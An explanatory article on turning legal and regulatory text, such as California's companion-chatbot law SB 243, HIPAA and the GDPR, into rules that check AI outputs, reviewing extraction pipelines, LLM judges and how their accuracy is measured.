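# Can language models reliably turn legal and regulatory text into enforceable output constraints?

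## The steps from a legal text to a constraint on output

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Businesses and public bodies now use language models to answer customers, patients and schoolchildren, and a growing body of law limits what the models may tell them. Applying that law to a particular reply requires an *output constraint*, a rule for deciding whether the reply may go out as it stands and what happens if it may not. Lawyers and engineers have mostly written these constraints by hand, but many of them now want a language model to read the statute or rulebook, derive rules from it and apply them to what an AI system tells its users.

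Chatbot developers want to turn legal text into output constraints because some statutes now regulate chatbots by name. A bank whose assistant discusses loans must make sure it follows consumer-credit rules, a hospital must keep patient records out of replies where they don't belong, and a social platform must apply both its own rules and national laws to millions of posts. Regulators and auditors need tests they can repeat on systems they didn't build. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, describe translating the rules by hand as slow and error-prone, and note that existing filter software enforces only the rules its users remember to write down.

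The process usually begins with one *provision* of a legal text, a numbered piece such as an article, section or clause. *Rule extraction* turns the provision into a structured record of who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. Where the wording allows more than one reading, a person or a model chooses one. The rule then needs a form that a machine can apply. *Formalization* translates it into logic or program code. Alternatively, the rule stays in English and goes into the prompt, the instructions that a language model receives. A *checker*, which is a program or model, receives an output, and often the rule as well, and labels the output compliant or non-compliant. Some checkers are ordinary code. Others are *guard models*, which developers train to classify another model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. Finally, the system shows the reply, blocks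 it, rewrites it, or adds whatever notice the law requires.

Datla and colleagues built a single pipeline that covers much of this process. It splits a policy document into paragraphs, picks out passages that appear to state duties, and has a language model fill in a record with fixed fields for scope, hazard, conditions, exceptions and requirement. Each record links to the passage it came from. Engineers can turn the same record into a filter on a running system or a batch of test prompts.

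Choosing how to read the legal text is the easiest of these steps to take without noticing. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) point out in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* that any formalization contains interpretive choices, and that a reviewer can see little of those choices when a language model made them.

### The running example: California's chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any operator who offers Californians a companion chatbot, meaning a system that gives human-like replies, can meet "a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

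One of its clauses is very precise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, section 22602(c)(2) requires "a clear and conspicuous notification to the user at least every three hours" while the conversation continues, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Section 22602(a) is much vaguer. It requires the operator to give notice that the chatbot is artificial whenever "a reasonable person" talking with it "would be misled" into thinking that it is human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

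On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Its final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes every duty in section 22602 that depended on knowing that a user is a minor, including the precise clause on the three-hour reminder, and leaves the reasonable-person clause unchanged. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that most replacement duties start on July 1, 2027. The three-hour rule is therefore still law in December 2026, but as the two acts are worded, neither that rule nor its successor will apply in the first half of 2027.

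The successor requires a notice that operators must reinforce "periodically during extended interactions", but it states no interval. It also sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. Because a successor can change the requirements, a program that encodes California law in this field needs a date on every rule.

Under Adam's Law, an operator that admits children must also write a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and the assessment must cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted. The law requires independent audits from 2029, but exempts operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032.

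### The parts of a provision

An *obligation* is a duty to do something, usually marked by the word "shall", as in the rule that an operator shall provide the reminder. A *prohibition* is a duty not to do something, as when Adam's Law bars operators from selling personal information that they gathered from a child through the chatbot. A *permission* leaves the choice open, as when SB 243 allows an injured user to sue.

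A *condition* states when a clause applies. The three-hour clause has two conditions: the operator knows that the user is a minor, and the conversation continues. An *exception* stops a clause from applying even when its conditions hold. Exceptions can have their own conditions. For instance, SB 243 exempts video-game bots only if they keep to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. Formal systems for law commonly give exceptions priority over rules. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) encodes the European Union's data protection regulation in a format where one satisfied exception defeats a rule, even when all the rule's conditions hold.

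A *definition* fixes what a term means throughout an act, and a *cross-reference* refers to another text. SB 243 combines the two when it defines "sexually explicit conduct" by citing a section of the United States Code. A model given only the bill must recall that section from training or guess. Adam's Law depends on a text that is still in draft. When an app store's age signal cannot establish a user's age, as often happens on the web, the law requires operators to follow a standard from a different California statute. Eichen and Leong expect the attorney general's regulations under that statute, due by the end of 2026, to settle what the standard requires in practice.

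### Precise rules and vague standards

A three-hour limit leaves little to argue about once the period has begun. Lawyers contrast precise rules like this with standards, which use words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate" and leave much of the decision to whoever applies them. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known illustration of how legal wording can leave a decision open, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording alone cannot settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart later called this property of legal words *open texture*. He thought careful drafting could never remove it entirely, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts.

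The two California clauses look quite different on their way from the statute to the screen:

| Step | Reminder to known minors | Notice that the chatbot is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Section 22602(c)(2) | Section 22602(a) |
| Extracted rule | If the operator knows the user is a minor and the conversation continues, remind at least every three hours | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, give a clear notice |
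| Chosen reading | Whether a lunch break ends a "continuing" conversation | Who the reasonable person is, and how much of the conversation counts |
| Encoded or prompted rule | A timer and an age flag on the account, in code | A question in English, for a language model |
| Checker | An ordinary program | A language model or guard model |
| Action | Insert the reminder | Insert the notice |

The timer applies only to products that the law covers, and coverage depends on the phrase about social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it remains unclear which products are in scope, especially among general-purpose systems. Eichen and Leong think the definition probably covers some of these systems.

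"Knows" is another word that must be interpreted, and a programmer can choose an interpretation without meaning to. The rule format that Nguyen and colleagues use treats any fact that hasn't been supplied as not established. This default gives the right answer under SB 243, because a user of unknown age triggers no reminder. But Adam's Law requires an operator to either determine each user's age or extend the children's protections to everyone, so treating users of unknown age as adults is an error.

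Some provisions also require operators to take precautions against certain outputs, rather than banning the outputs themselves. From July 2027, operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or praising the child excessively. One such sentence does not by itself prove a breach of that duty. A constraint that blocks every such sentence may be a sensible measure, but it applies a stricter standard to each reply than the statute does, and a company that reports each blocked sentence as a legal violation has misread the law.

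### From hand-written code to language models

Vernie and Grabmair trace the effort to treat law as logic to Layman Allen, who in 1957 used a handmade truth table to prove that a formal version of part of the US tax code was equivalent to the original. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions. The program could work out from facts about birth and parentage whether someone was a citizen. Later researchers designed programming languages for law itself, among them Catala (2021), in which a programmer writes code beside the statutory text it implements. All of this took experts a great deal of time. Language models can now draft such rules directly from a statute, so Nguyen and colleagues see the main difficulty as making sure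 that a well-formed rule is faithful to the law.

### Four meanings of "reliably"

To say that a model applies the law reliably can mean that the rule is faithful to the legal text, that the verdict matches that of experts, that the verdict depends on the rule, or that the verdict stays the same on repeated runs. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A logically sound rule can still be unfaithful to the law, as two ordinary summaries of Adam's Law show. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that an operator must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. For a credible and imminent threat, the statute requires operators either to notify a parent with a linked account or to give the child direct access to a crisis line. A separate section covers telling parents after a death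 or serious self-harm. The summary that GovBuddy prints above the statute describes a yearly risk assessment, but the text requires one before each new or substantially modified release. Either summary could easily be turned into a rule, but a checker built on it would enforce something California never enacted, and tests of the code against the rule would all pass.

Agreement with experts is easier to put a number on. The experts' answers serve as *gold labels*, against which researchers score the model's answers; Datla and colleagues had two people annotate each passage independently and a senior reviewer settle their disagreements. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the checker flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays low if either of them is low. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement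 between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Suppose that experts find 10 violations in 100 replies, and that a checker flags 20 replies, 8 of them real violations. Its precision is 0.40, its recall 0.80 and its F1 about 0.53. It matches the experts on 86 replies, but a checker that never flags anything would match them on 90. Kappa distinguishes the two checkers, at about 0.46 for the first and 0 for the second. Because experts are expensive, researchers often have a language model do the scoring instead. They need to compare such an *LLM judge* with experts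 before relying on its scores.

A checker can also match the experts without using the rule. A language model trained on text about children and chatbots might flag a missing reminder because reminders seem prudent. *Rule sensitivity* is how often a checker's verdict changes when a tester deletes the rule, reverses it or swaps it for another. Adam's Law will soon provide a natural test. A companion chatbot that talks with a known minor for four hours without a reminder breaks section 22602 on December 31, 2026, but not on January 2, 2027. If a checker is given the version of the section in force on each day and returns the same verdict both times, it is not applying the section.

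Ordinary code returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same input, but language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a borderline reply may pass on one run and fail on the next. Consistency is valuable because users in identical positions get the same treatment, but it is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct. Vernie and Grabmair ran three models five times each on three provisions to find the most consistent one for matching legal concepts across rival formalizations. They caution that a consistent model might still make the same mistake every time.

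## Extracting rules and finding those an output can break

The three-hour reminder clause in California's chatbot law, section 22602(c)(2), doesn't contain the words "operator", "shall" or "minor". All three are in the opening line of subdivision (c), which introduces a list of duties, so the clause binds nobody when read alone. Human readers apply the opening line to each item without noticing, but a program that has split the statute into pieces may lose that connection. Much of the work in rule extraction consists of putting such pieces back together.

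### Six steps from text to record

Policy-to-Tests, a pipeline that Datla and colleagues published in December 2025, does this work in six steps. They ran it on Articles 8 to 15 of the European Union's AI Act, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA (the American law on patient information), a voluntary risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard.

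The first step is to split the document. Datla and colleagues tried single sentences, overlapping windows of neighboring sentences, and whole paragraphs. Single sentences gave incomplete rules whenever the meaning depended on nearby words, as it does in the California clause. Overlapping windows led the model to extract the same rule several times. Paragraphs worked best, although a paragraph leaves out definitions that appear in other sections.

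In the optional second step, ordinary code looks for signs of a duty, such as words of obligation, exceptions, named actors, deadlines, thresholds and cross-references. This saves money because the language model reads less text, but the code misses duties that lack the usual cue words or run across several bullet points. The code also gives definitions less weight, which is risky with a statute like SB 243 because its exclusions for customer-service bots, video-game bots and voice assistants are all in the definition of a companion chatbot.

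Next, a language model fills in the record. Its prompt contains a few worked examples and a *schema*, a fixed list of fields and the kind of value each may hold. A second model, the judge, checks for a missing hazard, an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, or a requirement that conflicts with its own exception. If the judge finds a problem, a repair model makes the smallest edit that would fix it. Users can add further checks. One rewords the source clause slightly to see whether the extracted rule changes from a duty to its opposite. Another uses a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, to find rules that require and forbid the same thing.

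The fourth step removes duplicates, first by comparing fields and then by comparing meanings. Datla and colleagues illustrate it with two rules from Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which concerns the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. The first requires providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice. The second requires their processing records to state why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The pipeline merged them into one obligation. But a provider could record its reasons as required and still be wrong that no alternative would work, so a checker needs both rules.

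In the fifth step, a language model decides whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test and what evidence the test would need. The schema allows eight kinds of evidence, including written attestations and the system's inputs and outputs, logs and configuration. For rules that need only inputs and outputs, the sixth step generates test prompts. Some are harmless and should pass, and others are designed to provoke a violation.

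Processing the four documents cost about $20 in model fees and took between half an hour and three hours per document. Datla and colleagues estimate that experienced annotators would need five to eight minutes per rule, or 32 to 51 hours for all four documents. That estimate excludes the time a lawyer would need to check the machine's records.

### The California clauses as records

In the schema's main fields, the two clauses of SB 243 look like this:

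| Field | Reminder to known minors | Notice that the chatbot is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Section 22602(c)(2) | Section 22602(a) |
| Actor | Operator | Operator |
| Context | Continuing companion-chatbot conversation | Any companion-chatbot conversation |
| Hazard | A child talks for too long or forgets that the chatbot is not human | A user mistakes the chatbot for a human |
| Conditions | The operator knows that the user is a minor; the conversation continues | A reasonable person would be misled |
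| Requirement | By default, give a clear and conspicuous notice at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial |
| Exceptions | None in the clause; three excluded product types in section 22601(b)(2) | None in the clause; the same three exclusions |
| Testable | Yes | Only after someone settles who the reasonable person is |
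| Evidence | Inputs and outputs, logs, account data | Inputs and outputs |

Some of these entries come straight from the statute, but a model has to infer the hazard because neither clause names the harm it is meant to prevent. The schema also has a field for severity (low, medium or high), which the model would have to guess because SB 243 sets the same minimum damages for every violation.

The words "by default" are easy to omit from a record of the rule, but omitting them makes the rule stricter than the one California passed. They suggest that a user or parent might be able to turn the reminders off, although the statute doesn't mention such a setting.

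The schema that Datla and colleagues print requires the actor, the requirement and the testability label, but not the exceptions. A record can therefore omit an exception and still pass the format check. The schema also has no field for dates, so a record of the reminder clause could not show when the clause stops applying.

### How closely the records match human ones

Before scoring the pipeline, Datla and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed. The annotators first practiced on 30 items, and the researchers later mixed already-settled items into their work to check for drift. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 on whether a passage contains a rule, 0.76 on whether a rule is testable, and 0.64 on the hazard. For the actor, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle several labels at once, and got 0.63, which suggests that even careful readers disagree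 fairly often about whom a rule binds.

The pipeline's scores against the adjudicated answers vary by document:

| Document | Gold passages | Coverage | Span F1 | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

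Coverage is the share of rule-bearing passages for which the pipeline produced at least one rule, and span F1 is the F1 score for finding those passages. Field similarity measures how well the contents of an extracted rule match the human record. For the actor and the other scope fields, a record scores one if it shares at least one item with the human record and zero otherwise. For free-text fields such as conditions and requirements, a language model rates the resemblance from zero to one.

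Datla and colleagues write in their abstract that the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines on span- and rule-level metrics". For finding passages, this description is generous for three of the documents and doesn't fit the AI Act, where the pipeline missed nearly half of the passages. The results don't support it for the content of the rules, where the average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 is low on a scale with a maximum of 1. Missed passages may explain part of the shortfall if they count as zero, but even then the passages that the pipeline found would average only about 0.34 to 0.44.

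Most of the rules may be right even when the similarity score is low, because two people can describe the same hazard in quite different words and a strict rater would mark them down for it. The score should be compared with the similarity between two human annotators on the same scale. Datla and colleagues report human agreement only as kappa and alpha, so readers can't tell from the paper how far below a human the pipeline falls.

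Other details in the results call for caution. Coverage, as the paper defines it, is the same thing as recall. With a recall of 0.55, even perfect precision gives an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.55}{1 + 0.55} \approx 0.71,$$

so the published 0.79 for the AI Act cannot be right unless the two columns count matches differently. The accuracy figures for the testability labels repeat the coverage figures digit for digit. Taken literally, the model labeled every passage it found correctly, which is better than the annotators managed with each other. The human reviewers also worked from clauses that the pipeline had already selected, so a duty that the early filter skipped may never have reached the gold labels, and missing it would then have cost the pipeline nothing.

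The judge-and-repair step helped GPT-5-mini, the stronger of the two models that Datla and colleagues compared. It raised that model's coverage from 66 to 67 of the 71 gold passages in Microsoft's standard. The comparison apparently used only that document, since all of GPT-5-mini's coverage figures are exact fractions of 71. The number of passages on which the pipeline named at least one correct actor rose from 38 to 47, leaving 24 without one. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and the similarity of the requirement field fell from 0.40 to 0.27. The drop in coverage, which appears in the paper's own table, contradicts its claim that the step improved coverage for both models.

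### Few rules concern what a system says

Even a perfect record can't serve as an output constraint if the duty it describes doesn't concern outputs. The testability tags in Policy-to-Tests roughly indicate how often that happens. The middle column below converts the published percentages into counts.

| Document | Unique rules | Testable with any evidence | Checkable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
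| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 17 | 0 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 51 | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 66 | 31 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 105 | 7 |
| Sum of these rows | 385 | 239 | 45 |
| Total as published | 427 | 251 | 50 |

The published totals are larger than the sum of the rows. The 42-rule difference matches a fifth source that appears in the paper's count of gold labels but not in this table, so Datla and colleagues apparently left out a row. About 12% of the rules can be checked from inputs and outputs, with or without that row.

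The zero for the AI Act is less surprising given what those articles regulate. They require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, supply instructions, arrange human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. A single reply can't show whether the documentation is up to date or whether a trained employee could stop the system. Accuracy does concern outputs, but measuring it requires many outputs and a set of known answers. The choice of articles also matters, because Article 50, which Datla and colleagues did not include, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and a missing notice would be visible in the conversation.

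HIPAA scores much higher because the Privacy Rule governs who may learn what about a patient, and a chatbot's reply can itself be an unlawful disclosure. The three rules that Datla and colleagues later built into a running assistant all came from HIPAA. But an output check can't cover 46 of the 77 HIPAA rules, such as those requiring hospitals to train staff, appoint a privacy official and answer patients' requests for their own records.

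A language model assigned these tags, so the exact counts are not very reliable. A stricter rubric could easily move a few rules from one column to another. But most of the rules in the four documents are duties such as keeping records, and a stricter rubric would be very unlikely to reclassify those as duties about replies.

An output check can test more of the duties in chatbot statutes. SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial, a break reminder and a referral to a crisis line, all of which appear in the conversation. It also requires operators to publish their crisis protocol and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which an output check cannot test. More of the duties in Adam's Law concern the company's internal workings. The duties that Eichen and Leong list include a published child-safety policy, which a reviewer would look for on a website,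 and a default setting that turns off persistent memory of past conversations, which a reviewer would look for in the configuration. An operator that allows children could therefore break the law in several ways even if a filter caught every violation in its chatbot's replies.

### When a language model marks the work

Expert annotation is slow, and Guliani, Gill and colleagues at Vanguard, the American fund manager, tried to do without it in *De Jure* (2026). They tested their pipeline on the US Investment Advisers Act, HIPAA and the EU AI Act.

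Their record is more detailed than the one in Policy-to-Tests. It divides each rule into an action, its object, the method, conditions, constraints such as deadlines, exceptions, penalties, the purpose, and the exact words of the source. Every record must include the exceptions field, even if empty, so the model at least has to check whether there are any. A separate part holds the dates the section took effect or changed. This would help with California's law only if the pipeline also processed Adam's Law, because the text of SB 243 doesn't indicate that a later act will repeal part of it.

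A judge model then scores the extraction on 19 criteria. Six concern the section's metadata, such as its title and citation, five concern definitions, and eight concern the rules. The pipeline goes through them in that order because a mistake in a definition affects every rule that uses the term. If the average score at any stage falls below 90%, the extracting model receives the judge's criticisms and tries again. The pipeline allows up to three attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

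Total scores were at least 4.7 out of 5 for every law and model tested. Guliani and colleagues also compared De Jure's HIPAA rules with those that Datla and colleagues had released. A language model wrote 100 questions about HIPAA. Another model answered each question twice, once with the most relevant rules from each collection, and a judge model picked the better answer. The judge saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first answer shown. It preferred the answers based on De Jure's rules in 73.8% of comparisons when the answering model received one rule, and in 84.0% when it received ten.

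In De Jure, language models extracted the rules, scored them, wrote the questions, answered them and chose the winning answers. No lawyer checked the extracted rules against the law. Datla and colleagues scored their pipeline against human answers on the same two laws, HIPAA and the AI Act, and found field similarities of about 0.25. De Jure may well be the better pipeline, but most of the gap between 0.26 and 94% probably comes from the change in scoring method.

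The repair loop makes the scores harder to interpret. The pipeline keeps the attempt that the judge scores highest, so further attempts cannot lower the final score, even if they make the rule less faithful to the source text. In tests of the retry limit, the largest gain was in the score for definitions, which rose by 1.25 points out of 5 when the pipeline was allowed a second retry. The definitions may have improved, or the pipeline may just have had more chances to get a high score.

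Guliani and colleagues argue that their judge is not simply lenient. They had ranked the three laws by how regular the drafting is, and the scores followed that order, from about 4.84 for the Advisers Act to 4.76 for HIPAA and 4.71 for the AI Act. This suggests that the judge responds to something real in the texts, but a judge could give lower scores on messily drafted laws and still miss the same legal mistake in all three. On the Advisers Act, every model received a perfect score for not inventing content, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Guliani and colleagues conclude that the fixed schema has eliminated fabrication, but a judge that is bad at spotting fabrication would have given the same scores.

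Their own showcase example contains a mistake that the judge let through. Under a HIPAA security provision, section 164.306(b), hospitals and their contractors "may use any security measures" that reasonably and appropriately implement the standards. The first extraction summarized this as "must implement security measures" for covered entities. The judge scored it 0.55, citing an incomplete summary and the wrong rule type. After one repair, the summary mentioned both groups and the factors they should weigh, but it still had "must" where the regulation has "may". The judge passed this version with a score of 0.90 and full marks for accuracy. It noted that the flexibility "could be made more explicit", but called this a minor omission.

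The word "must" has some basis, because an earlier paragraph of the section obliges hospitals to protect electronic records. But paragraph (b)(1) lets them choose the means, and the record presents that freedom as a second duty. The record also lists the size of the organization, its technical infrastructure and the cost of the measures as conditions. A condition should be either true or false, so that a program can decide whether the rule applies, and "costs of security measures" is neither. The regulation lists these as factors to weigh, along with a fourth, the probability and criticality of risks to the data. The fourth is missing from both the record and the abridged source text printed beside it, yet the judge gave the record five out of five for completeness.

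A judge model is still useful. In the showcase it flagged that the first summary left out the hospitals' contractors, and it would probably also catch empty fields and garbled citations. It can also compare two versions of a prompt with little effort. The preference test gives some evidence that De Jure's records are more useful for answering questions, although part of the advantage may come from the exact statutory wording in each record. None of this can establish that a rule is faithful to the law, because a judge that misreads the law the same way as the extractor will approve the rule.

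### What human readers noticed

People can be lenient too. In *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B turned 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin, a format that describes how software should behave in statements beginning with "Given", "When" and "Then". California's reminder would read roughly, "Given a user known to be a minor, when three hours of conversation have passed, then show the notice."

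Ten students at the University of Ottawa, from senior undergraduates to doctoral candidates, each rated 12 of the 60 results, with two students rating each result. In 95% of the 120 assessments, the student found the text mostly or fully relevant to the provision, and in 94%, mostly or fully complete. The two models did about equally well.

The students' written comments were much more critical than their scores, with 64 of 105 pointing out a problem. Thirteen mentioned missing clauses, eight mentioned whole requirements left out, and 16 mentioned off-topic or invented content. The study had no gold labels, and the raters were software students without legal training, so the high completeness scores mostly show that the text looked complete to them. The specific complaints are better evidence because anyone can check them against the law.

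One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid on the assumption that it is at 20 °C. This most naturally means measuring the liquid and then adjusting the result by calculation. The model instead wrote a rule that the liquid must be at 20 °C, and added that the system should otherwise display a warning and refuse to record the measurement. Both students who reviewed this rule objected to the invented warning.

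The model made a subtler error with a labeling provision. The provision applies when a food was made entirely abroad and its label names a responsible business in Canada. It requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" before that name, in English and French, unless the label shows the food's origin. The model turned the condition of naming a Canadian business into a duty that applies whenever the label does not show the origin, and it dropped the required words. A checker built on the model's rule would reject lawful labels that name no Canadian business and accept unlawful ones that name a business without the required words.

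Between June 2024 and February 2025, a team that included Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested language models on American rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Answers to questions about these rules are often numbers. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, when the team asked GPT-4o to find the rules in a policy document by itself, the results were unreliable and changed with the wording of the prompt. The team then wrote a template by hand, with slots for items such as income limits and citizenship requirements, and asked the model to fill it in for each state.

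Without the policy documents, the model got every income and asset limit wrong in every state, but it was right every time on citizenship and work requirements, which tend to be the same across states. It was probably filling in the template from memory, which works for rules that are the same everywhere but not for local figures that change often. Giving it the documents largely fixed the numbers. In a separate test, summaries based on official documents were generally accurate but often left out information needed to decide whether a person qualifies.

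These results may not carry over to less familiar laws. A model that has seen HIPAA thousands of times in training could produce a good record of it from memory, but might do far worse on a regulation from last month. A hand-made template is limited too, because the model fills only the slots that the designer thought of. The Georgetown team also found that rules depend on each other. For example, a household's income limit changes when one member is elderly or disabled, and a slot that holds a single number can't express that.

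Newer models have replaced all those in these studies, so the error rates are probably out of date. The kinds of error may last longer, because several stem from how legislators write, with the subject of a sentence in one place and its exceptions in another.

### Recurring errors and how they show

Datla and colleagues list the failures that recurred in their own pipeline: weakened or missing qualifiers, duties assigned to the wrong party, nested exceptions, conditions that lie outside the extracted passage, and blurred differences between "may", "should" and "shall". The other studies give examples of several of these, and of duties that models omitted or made up.

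| Error | Example | Effect on a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | "By default" disappears from California's reminder clause | May flag an operator whose user turned the reminders off |
| Lost exception | A record of section 22602 leaves out the exclusion for video-game bots | Flags products that the law does not cover |
| Wrong actor | A duty to file with a regulator becomes the regulator's duty | Never tests the company that has to file |
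| "May" becomes "must" | HIPAA's freedom to choose security measures becomes an obligation | Flags lawful choices |
| Missed cross-reference | A model defines "sexually explicit conduct" without the federal statute that SB 243 cites | Applies a definition from memory |
| Omitted duty | "Imported by" disappears from the Canadian labeling rule | Passes unlawful labels |
| Invented duty | A warning for any liquid that is not at 20 °C | Flags lawful measurements |

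The wrong-actor example comes from Guliani and colleagues, who instruct their extracting model not to confuse the party that must act with the party on the receiving end. In the food-safety study, a model made a similar mistake when it applied requirements meant only for horses to birds as well.

The usual scores can fail to show when a model omits an exception. In the comparison on Microsoft's standard, GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 for exception similarity, by far its best field, and 0.44 for conditions. Most rules probably have no exception, so a model that leaves the field blank is usually right. A better test would score exceptions only on rules that have them.

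Somebody usually complains when a rule is too strict and blocks a lawful reply, but a rule that is too loose can go unnoticed until a regulator or an injured user finds the violation. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious failure, since software with a missing requirement passes all of its tests. Test prompts that a pipeline generates from its own records don't catch these omissions, because the pipeline generates no prompts for a duty it didn't record.

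A reviewer who compares each extracted record with its source can catch a wrong actor or a "must" that should be "may", and the exact quotation in each De Jure record makes that comparison quick. But to find a duty that the model skipped, the reviewer has to go through the statute clause by clause and look for each clause's record. This takes much longer and uses up a good part of the time that automatic extraction was supposed to save.

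## Encoding rules as logic or program code

An extracted record is still written in English, so for every reply a person or a model has to read its "conditions" field and decide whether the words fit the case. Formalizing the record means doing most of that reading once, in advance.

### What code adds and what it demands

Code gives the same verdicts until someone edits it, but a language model accessed over the internet can change even if its name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules in which one exception can switch off another. On 58 insurance cases, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% in March 2026 and 100% in April, with the same prompt and no announced change of version. A company relying on its March tests would not have known that the model's behavior had changed.

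In the March tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected seven cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and it failed them again in all 70 repeat attempts. A prompt that targeted the problem cut the wrongful rejections to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April the model was getting most of the seven right. Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, which builds a rule engine, and their engine gave the expected answer in all 225 of their cases. This perfect score is weak evidence of legal accuracy, because they scored the engine against formal rules that it was built to execute.

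A program can also list which conditions held and which rule produced the verdict, so an auditor can find the step that went wrong. A solver can check the rules for conflicts before anyone uses them. For example, if a company encodes California's three-hour reminder alongside its own rule that the chatbot must not interrupt anyone in the first four hours, the solver would report that no schedule of messages satisfies both.

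However, somebody has to write down every assumption. A lawyer reading the reminder clause would probably assume that a child who moves from a phone to a laptop is still in the same conversation, but a timer that runs separately on each device would start again from zero. The program also needs its facts in a fixed vocabulary. It can read a clock, but if a user mentions that she is in seventh grade, a language model usually has to turn that remark into the fact "known minor". The guarantee of identical answers applies only after that conversion.

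### Article 20 of the GDPR as a tree

Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right to data portability, which lets them take their data from one service to another. Nguyen and colleagues had language models encode the article as a tree of conditions and exceptions. In plain words, the core rule is:

```
The person has a right to data portability
  IF ALL of these hold:
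    (a) the person has asked for the data
    (b) the data are personal data about that person
    (c) the company relies on consent or a contract to process them
    (d) the company processes them by automated means
  UNLESS:
    (e) granting the request would harm other people's rights
```

As a formula, with $R$ for the right, this is

$$R = a \land b \land c \land d \land \lnot e$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not".

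One test scenario concerns Sofia, who pays a monthly fee for a fitness app called PulsePath. The app collects her heart rate, sleep and running routes from her watch. She wants to switch to a competitor, so she asks PulsePath in writing for her data in a machine-readable file. PulsePath offers only screenshots or PDF summaries.

| Part of the rule | Fact in Sofia's case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Request | She wrote to PulsePath | True |
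| (b) Her personal data | Heart rate, sleep, routes | True |
| (c) Consent or contract | Monthly subscription | True |
| (d) Automated means | PulsePath's cloud servers | True |
| (e) Harm to others | No such fact supplied | False by default |
| Right to data portability | | True |

The program concludes that Sofia has the right. It correctly leaves PulsePath's refusal out of the calculation, because a company cannot cancel a right by ignoring it. The result therefore doesn't show whether PulsePath complied. To determine that, a checker would need another rule for what the company must deliver and in what format.

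The core rule gives the right answer for Sofia's request, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a clean success, but it omits a limit in Article 20. The article covers only data that the person has provided to the company. European regulators count readings from a watch as provided, but not conclusions the company draws from them, such as PulsePath's "training readiness" scores. If Sofia had asked for the scores alone, the rule would still have returned true.

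### Tax forms, the clearest success

*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) uses language models to turn American tax forms into programs. Ordinary code first lists each form's numbered lines and boxes and creates an empty function for each one that needs a calculation. A language model then fills in the functions from the official instructions. The programs for 26 federal and state forms total more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

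One function computes the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. For most filers in 2025, the cap starts at $40,000, falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, and never goes below $10,000. A filer with an income of $550,000 therefore has a cap of

$$40{,}000 - 0.30 \times (550{,}000 - 500{,}000) = 25{,}000$$

dollars. Other cells use that number, and some chains of calculation run to 30 steps.

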